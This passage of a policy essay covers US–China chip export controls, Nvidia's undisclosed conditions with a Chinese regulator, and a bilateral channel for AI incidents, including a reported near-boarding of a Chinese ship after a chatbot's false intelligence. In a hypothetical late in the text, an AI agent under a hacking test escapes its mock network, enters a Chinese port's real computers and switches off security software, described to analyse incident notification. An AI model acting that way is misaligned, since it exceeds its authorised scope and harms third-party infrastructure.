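Outsiders could not count the H200 licences until 19 November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee published files from the Commerce Department. Cameron reports that the files showed officials had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese firms. The approved chips were not necessarily delivered. According to AsiaOne, Bessent spoke the next day of a "paucity of orders" from China, which he attributed to Chinese efforts to build chips at home.

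### What Nvidia promised a Chinese regulator

Nvidia had also made promises to China's competition regulator, though these were not an agreement between governments. In 2020 it was buying Mellanox, an Israeli company whose networking equipment connects large numbers of chips, for $6.9 billion. It needed the regulator's approval because Mellanox did so much business in China. China Money Network's *Nvidia’s China Deal Kept From U.S. Investors Raises National Security Questions* (2026) says that the regulator set seven conditions but did not publish the last two. One condition required Nvidia to keep supplying its chips and Mellanox equipment to China.

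On 2 December 2026, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told the House committees about a withheld condition. ABC News' *Nvidia agreed to ‘non public’ conditions with China to get key technology* (2026), an Associated Press report, says Nvidia agreed to keep Mellanox's engineering operations and staff in Israel. Teter believed the regulators feared losing access to the technology if the work moved to the United States. He said Nvidia had planned to leave it in Israel anyway. When a questioner called the terms confidential, he called them "non-public, not confidential from you all" instead. A congressional summary described the condition more harshly, as a promise not to bring "critical technology" to the United States.

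CBS News (2026) calls this a "secret agreement" that helped state-controlled companies get around American export controls. The conditions were not entirely secret, since American lawyers pointed out in 2020 that the regulator had redacted its decision. Nvidia can hardly have accepted them to evade Washington's main controls on AI chips, which date from October 2022. The more serious concern is that Chinese firms could later use Mellanox equipment to link weaker chips into more capable systems, and Nvidia had given Beijing a say in where engineers worked on that technology. According to CBS, Nvidia did not tell investors about the agreement for more than three years.

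The duty to keep supplying China also gave Beijing leverage, because American export controls could stop Nvidia from shipping products it had promised to supply. In September 2025, during the Madrid talks, the Chinese regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the conditions. After Busan, the White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies. If so, the two governments had bargained over the consequences of a promise that neither the American public nor, it seems, Congress had seen in full.

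### The rule of 16 November 2026

American rules had long stopped Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, but the companies could still rent time on them in countries like Malaysia and Thailand. This was allowed because BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, and had confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

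The new rule closes much of this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre if the exporter knows the data centre will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users. It also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts shipments to American companies and their subsidiaries if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

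BIS released the rule on 16 November, as Trump left for Asia, and it took effect on the 19th, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the Commerce Department was scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling, and that Trump often makes threats about technology before meeting Xi. Both motives could have played a part. The rule left room to bargain, because BIS will judge applications case by case and existing data centres have 90 days to obtain a licence. That deadline falls in mid-February, after the next Trump–Xi meeting in Miami.

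Beijing objected the next day. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to "common understandings reached by the two sides", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the two leaders' "important consensus". It threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked for talks, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

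The ministry had been milder in June, after Washington moved in May to close an earlier loophole in the chip rules. In Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson accuses Washington of abusing export controls but mentions neither a consensus nor countermeasures. By Lipson's test, the November complaint is a sign that Beijing thought it had an understanding. But neither ministry cited any specific term, and Beijing had an obvious reason to claim it had been wronged, since Xi was about to meet Trump.

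The Financial Times had reported in July 2025, citing unnamed current and former officials, that the administration had told BIS to avoid tough moves against China during trade talks. Such an instruction would explain the Chinese complaint if Beijing had come to rely on it, but it could also have been a tactical choice that nobody promised to continue. No published document or named official supports the claim that Washington secretly promised to stop issuing new chip controls.

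### Which department made the promise?

In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff.

A few days earlier, Bessent had publicly blamed the Commerce Department for failing to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. He said the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the trade representative had wanted to blacklist the company for months (Deccan Chronicle, *Bessent Blames Lutnick for Not Blacklisting Nvidia Partner Megaspeed*, 2026). "Commerce has the pen," he added (Lotz, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*, 2026).

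Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), another Associated Press report. If he was right, Lutnick held back for Beijing's benefit, but that does not mean anyone had promised Beijing he would. The Commerce and Justice departments explained the delay differently, saying that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and that Justice had taken over a criminal case.

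Suppose Lutnick had privately assured a Chinese official that no more chip restrictions were coming. He could have kept his word only until the Treasury and the White House wrote a rule themselves and had his department issue it. An assurance from Bessent might have been no safer, because although he had led the American side in the trade talks, his own department helped write the rule that Beijing said broke the consensus.

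An assurance from the president would carry more weight, since the National Security Council works for him and he can overrule any department. But officials who don't know about a presidential promise can break it by doing their ordinary work. To prevent that, the White House would have to review every chip measure before its release, which would eventually lead someone to ask why.

### A secret pause

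Washington could secretly promise not to issue new chip controls for a year in return for Beijing's promise to approve rare-earth licences quickly. Beijing would notice at once if Washington broke its promise by publishing a new rule. It would also soon learn of controls imposed by private letter to a chipmaker, because deliveries to Chinese customers would stop.

A period without new rules would be less informative, because Washington might have had none ready. The invented figures below show how much this matters. Beijing initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the promise is real. Even if it is, there is a 2 per cent chance of a new rule every three months, through accident or bad faith.

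| What Washington promises not to do | Chance it would happen in any three months without a promise | Beijing's confidence after three quiet months | After a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue any new chip rule | 30% | 58% | 79% |
| Issue one named rule that is ready to publish | 90% | 91% | Over 99% |

Three months without new chip controls give Beijing little evidence that Washington is keeping a general promise of restraint, because there was a 70 per cent chance of such a period even without a promise. Beijing learns much more when Washington holds back a specific rule that Beijing knows is ready.

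The term "new controls" would also cause trouble. Blacklisting Megaspeed would apply an existing rule to one more company, and prosecuting smugglers would enforce rules already in place. Beijing might count both as new controls, while Washington might count neither. A confidential text could define the term, but the officials applying the rules would need to see the definition.

Congress could undo the bargain without knowing it existed. The House has already passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips. If such a bill became law, the president would have to break the promise, defy the law or explain why he wanted the law changed. Even if the reporting rules did not require him to disclose a non-binding promise, a committee could expose it, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee exposed the H200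 approvals.

Some senators want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers, which would cost Dutch and Japanese companies sales. If Washington asked for that while secretly sparing its own chip companies, both allies would probably stop cooperating once they found out. They might become suspicious earlier if American diplomats suddenly stopped pressing them.

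Companies would also watch closely, since billions of dollars depend on the rules. An executive who learned of the pause could order inventory or buy shares before competitors knew, so a leak would raise suspicions of corruption as well as weakness. Companies that wanted tighter controls on Chinese rivals would have a strong reason to publicise the pause.

### A published pause

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is an alternative to undisclosed terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it in November 2025 with an end date a year away. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. China extended its own suspensions by two months at the same time. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) lists extra tariffs, special port fees and export controls on 16 American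 entities among the measures China kept on hold.

Washington's pause of the rule was public, so Congress could object without first having to discover it, and other departments knew about it too. The end date limited how long Washington would go without the rule and gave each side a reason to keep its part of the bargain if it wanted an extension.

The pause did not cover everything Beijing cared about, and Washington issued the remote-access rule a week after extending it. But the two governments continued to observe the terms both had published while they argued about remote access, at least at first. On 24 November, a week after threatening countermeasures, China extended another suspension of controls on goods with military uses until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

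Short extensions make it hard for companies to plan a factory, because the rule may return in two months. A published pause also lets critics attack the president for conceding, while a secret one would spare him that until it leaked. But Trump suspended the Affiliates Rule openly, kept it suspended for a year and then extended the suspension, so he could evidently withstand the criticism.

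## AI incidents and escalation: what to tell the other side in private

When a military acts on an AI system's mistake, Washington and Beijing may have only hours to resolve the incident, whereas they can argue about a chip rule for months. One of the two governments may not even know that anything has gone wrong.

### The ship that American forces nearly boarded

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

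According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command questioned an AI chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Its familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence work.

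Military aircraft were already in the air, and two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. One source said the report "almost started a war", though a boarding might have led only to a furious protest.

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. The story has already changed a little in the retelling. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP report, notes that CNN did not specify where the ship was bound. Global Times' Chinese-language account, *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……*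 (2026), says the false report described the ship as taking the components to Iran.

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. On 21 September, a New York Times reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the story, and he said he was not aware of it (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 21, 2026*, 2026). Chinese state media had been covering it for two days. But Beijing had good reason not to start a quarrel, because it had just announced that Xi would visit Washington that week.

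AI's share of the blame is debatable. Global Times mentions social media users who thought the American military was using AI as an excuse for old failings, such as the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. An even closer precedent, also without AI, is from 1993, when Washington accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The dispute kept the ship at sea for weeks, until inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found no such ingredients. AI's role in 2026 seems to have been to help one analyst quickly produce a polished report that other people believed.

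People also made every decision that mattered, from circulating the report to launching the aircraft. If the boarding had gone ahead, it would have complied with all three versions of the promise on human involvement that Bessent described in November.

### What the two governments agreed in September

A week after CNN's story, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI stands for "super intelligence"). Berkowitz reports that Bessent had focused on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the previous weekend, just after the story appeared. Despite the timing, no public evidence shows that the near-boarding, or the news of it, led to the agreement, and the military had known about the near-boarding since the spring.

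The White House said Beijing had accepted that term, but the American and Chinese texts differ even on this. A reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the White House's announcement the next day. In Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), a spokesperson replies that China takes the American position seriously and respects the American wording, and that the parties can hold further discussions and seek consensus. Respecting the wording is less than adopting it, and the two governments would not need to seek consensus if they had already agreed on the term. In the same short answer, the spokesperson confirms that Trump and Xi discussed AI in depth but does not mention a channel.

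The choice of term could affect what officials use the channel for. Many people use "superintelligence" to mean a machine far more capable than any human. An official who read the agreement that way might decide that the channel didn't cover a chatbot's mistake about a ship's cargo.

Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents are serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The Soviet Union and the United States settled similar questions about nuclear accidents in a public agreement in 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war, and of any unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems that could create such a risk.

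A similar rule for AI would be harder to write because AI systems make mistakes every day, mostly in private companies, whereas only governments owned nuclear weapons and accidents with them were rare. One possible rule would require a notice, whatever the cause, when the other government could see the effects and mistake them for an attack, or when it needed to act to protect itself. Under that rule, Washington would probably not have had to report the near-boarding unless the ship's crew had noticed the aircraft. Few governments would obey a stricter rule that covered near misses, since it would have required Washington to tell Beijing that it had been about to board a Chinese ship, and perhaps to reveal that it had intercepted signals about the cargo.

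It is also unclear who would send the notice. Bessent's Treasury would not normally hear about a mistake at Special Operations Command or in a company's laboratory. Someone would have to require the command and the company to report mistakes, and decide how quickly they must do so. The 1971 agreement used the word "immediately", but an engineer may need hours to work out whether a software fault is real. Shen Yi, a Fudan University scholar quoted by Feng, argues that cooperation need not involve sharing core algorithms, military models or sensitive data. A first notice could probably leave those out, but the other side's follow-up questions might be hard to answer without them.

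No public account seems to describe a test of the channel or a real message sent through it. Bessent's announcement in November gave the channel another possible use, because either government could now ask whether a human had approved a particular attack. But asking would help little until the two sides agreed on what a human has to approve.

### Two military calls

The two militaries had already agreed in 2008 to set up a telephone link between their defence ministries. In 2014 they signed a memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities, and in 2015 they added an annex on using the link in a crisis. These arrangements are for military crises, whatever the cause, while the September channel is for AI incidents, including non-military ones. An incident involving an armed drone with faulty software could fall under both, and officials would lose time if each office assumed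 that the other was alerting the foreign government.

On 30 October 2020, four days before the US presidential election, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, privately called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng. Intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack, and Milley assured Li that none was coming. At the end of December the Chinese asked for another call, and the two men spoke on 8 January 2021, two days after the riot at the US Capitol.

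The journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa revealed the calls in a book that September and reported that Milley had also promised to call Li before any attack. Trump, by then out of office, called this treason. Milley told senators that the defence secretary's staff had coordinated both calls, that eight people sat in on the first and eleven on the second, and that he had sent summaries to other agencies. Christopher Miller, the acting defence secretary at the time of the second call, denied authorising it.

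Milley knew of no plan to attack, was senior enough to be believed, and could correct a specific fear. Nobody can show that China would have done anything dangerous without the call, but making it had little downside. His reported promise to warn Li of an attack was harder to rely on. If a president had ordered a surprise attack, Milley would have had to break either his word to Li or his duty to the president, and Li could not know which he would choose. Officers can use a military line to pass on what they know to be true now, but it is much less suited to promises about decisions that someone else will make.

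The other call never took place. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States to the coast of South Carolina. The Pentagon immediately requested a secure call between Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin and the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China's defence ministry said a few days later that it had declined because Washington, by using force, had failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

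The phone line itself was working. American officials tend to see a crisis line as a safety measure that is most useful when relations are worst. Chinese officials have often treated military contact as a part of the relationship that Beijing can suspend in protest. They have also worried that safety arrangements make American forces more comfortable operating close to China's coast.

Relations had improved by the September summit. At a briefing that week by China's defence ministry (2026), a reporter pointed out that theatre commanders from the two countries had met in August, and asked whether higher-level military talks would resume. The spokesperson, Jiang Bin, said China wanted more communication and proper management of differences, but did not say whether the talks would resume. If the incident channel also depends on good relations, it may fail after the first serious incident.

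The balloon is also an example of an accident report that came too late. It entered American airspace over Alaska on 28 January. On 3 February, a day after the Pentagon revealed the balloon, Beijing said publicly that it was a civilian weather craft that had blown off course. Washington was sure it was a surveillance balloon and largely disbelieved the explanation. But in June President Biden said that the balloon had blown off course and that Xi had not known where it was. Part of Beijing's explanation was apparently true, but Beijing had combined it with a claim about the balloon's purpose that Washington did not believe. An early private call might have worked better, though Beijing would have had to either admit to spying or not mention the balloon's purpose.

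### A malfunction, step by step

In one hypothetical accident, an American company is testing whether an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, can break into a mock computer network. An engineer has mistakenly left the mock network connected to the internet. The agent uses that connection to enter a Chinese port operator's real computers and starts switching off their security software.

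#### Detection

The company's engineers notice strange traffic after three hours and need another four to confirm that the port is real. Keeping quiet during this time is sensible, because criminals could use the same route into the port. But the company's lawyers may advise it to wait much longer, and Washington cannot report an accident it has not heard about. The port's staff may spot the intrusion first and trace it to the United States.

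#### The private notice

Washington doesn't yet know the whole story and now has to decide whether to tell Beijing anyway. In the table, Beijing initially thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the intrusion is a deliberate attack. All the figures in the table are invented.

| What Beijing receives | Chance of this after an accident | Chance of this after a deliberate attack | Beijing's new estimate that it was deliberate |
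|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt notice | 90% | 30% | 18% |
| A notice only after Beijing complains | 90% | 80% | 37% |
| A prompt notice listing every affected machine | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| No notice | 10% | 70% | 82% |

The first estimate comes from comparing two possibilities. The chance that the intrusion was deliberate and Washington sent a false notice as cover is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The chance that it was an accident and Washington sent an honest notice is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. After receiving a notice, Beijing should therefore put the chance that the intrusion was deliberate at 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.54), or about 18 per cent, down from 40 per cent.

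A late notice does very little to convince Beijing, because an attacker who had been caught would also call the intrusion an accident. A full list of the machines the agent accessed is much more convincing, because Beijing can check it and a real attacker would not want to give up that access. But the list is also harder for an honest government to send, because it shows what the agent can do and how closely the company can track the agent.

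The last row shows a danger of having a channel. If Beijing expects Washington to report accidents, it will take silence as a sign of an attack. That would be a mistake if Washington often failed to hear about accidents in time. Suppose Washington learned of only half of them soon enough, and so sent a prompt notice after 45 per cent of accidents. Beijing's estimate after silence should then be 46 per cent, close to where it started. The channel's usefulness therefore depends on the reporting rules for companies and military units, and Beijing needs to know roughly how well those rules work.

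Sending the notice privately lets Washington admit a mistake before reporters and politicians on both sides demand retaliation. It also keeps other hackers from learning about the weakness in the port's computers. But a false notice could give an attacker several more hours. Beijing can limit this danger by continuing to defend the port while it waits to retaliate, so a false notice would only delay its response.

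Washington would also have to decide whether to reveal how the agent got in. The Chinese port needs to know this to fix the security flaw, but disclosing it would also inform Chinese government hackers, and American ports may run the same software. As a compromise, Washington could send the first notice at once and the technical details two days later, after American ports have had time to install a fix. The Chinese port would be exposed in the meantime, so Washington could advise it to disconnect the affected machines.

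#### The reply

Beijing should acknowledge the notice within minutes, even if it has nothing else to say, so that Washington knows someone has read it. If Beijing then asks about a machine that was not on the American list, it may help the company find a second copy of the agent, but it also reveals how well China monitors its networks. Beijing could also use its questions to press for details about the model that it does not need in order to fix the port. Washington could refuse such requests more easily if Beijing had to submit each question in writing with a technical reason.

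#### The correction

Once the company shuts down the agent, the port can see for itself that the hostile traffic has stopped. This is much easier to check than a promise about who approves a torpedo launch. But the company still has the agent's logs, which may contain passwords and a map of the port's network. Washington can promise that the company will delete the logs, but Beijing cannot confirm that it has. Beijing would be better off having the port change the passwords and rearrange the network than relying on the promise.

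#### Later disclosure

Officials should expect the story to come out. At least four people told CNN about the Chinese ship within about half a year. If Washington and Beijing have said nothing before the story breaks, people will suspect a cover-up, even if both governments behaved well. Other ports may also remain exposed to the same fault because nobody has warned them.

The two governments could agree in advance on a timetable for disclosing an incident. They might warn allies with vulnerable ports within a day, tell the relevant committees of Congress within a week, and publish a short account after 90 days. Software researchers often give a company about that long to fix a flaw before publicizing it. The account could leave out the port's name and the details of the agent. A fixed timetable would sometimes force publication at a bad moment, such as the week of a summit, but if the governments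 could postpone publication, they would probably always find a reason to do so.

### When a message becomes a promise

None of this requires a secret agreement. The channel's existence is public, so legislators can ask who runs it and how often officials use it. Only the messages are confidential, and only for a time. In them, the sender reports what happened and what it is doing about it. A false message can cause great harm, but it does not leave the next president with a hidden obligation.

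That would change if Beijing offered to keep quiet about the port in exchange for a favour, such as keeping a Chinese company off an American blacklist. If Washington agreed and hid the trade, they would have made a secret side agreement, which the Commerce Department could unknowingly break by blacklisting the company. Such a bargain might be tempting during an embarrassing accident, when the people on the line are already talking in confidence. Robert Kennedy's meeting with Dobrynin in October 1962 shows how easily one conversation can include both a warning and a concession.

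The governments could make this less likely by staffing the channel only with duty officers who have no authority to bargain. Each side would log every message, and lawyers would review any that contained a commitment about future conduct. US lawyers would also have to decide whether the Case–Zablocki Act required the administration to report the commitment to Congress. A promise to delete the port's passwords would probably pass without trouble, but one about the blacklist would need to go through ordinary negotiations, where the officials who have to carry it out would hear about it.
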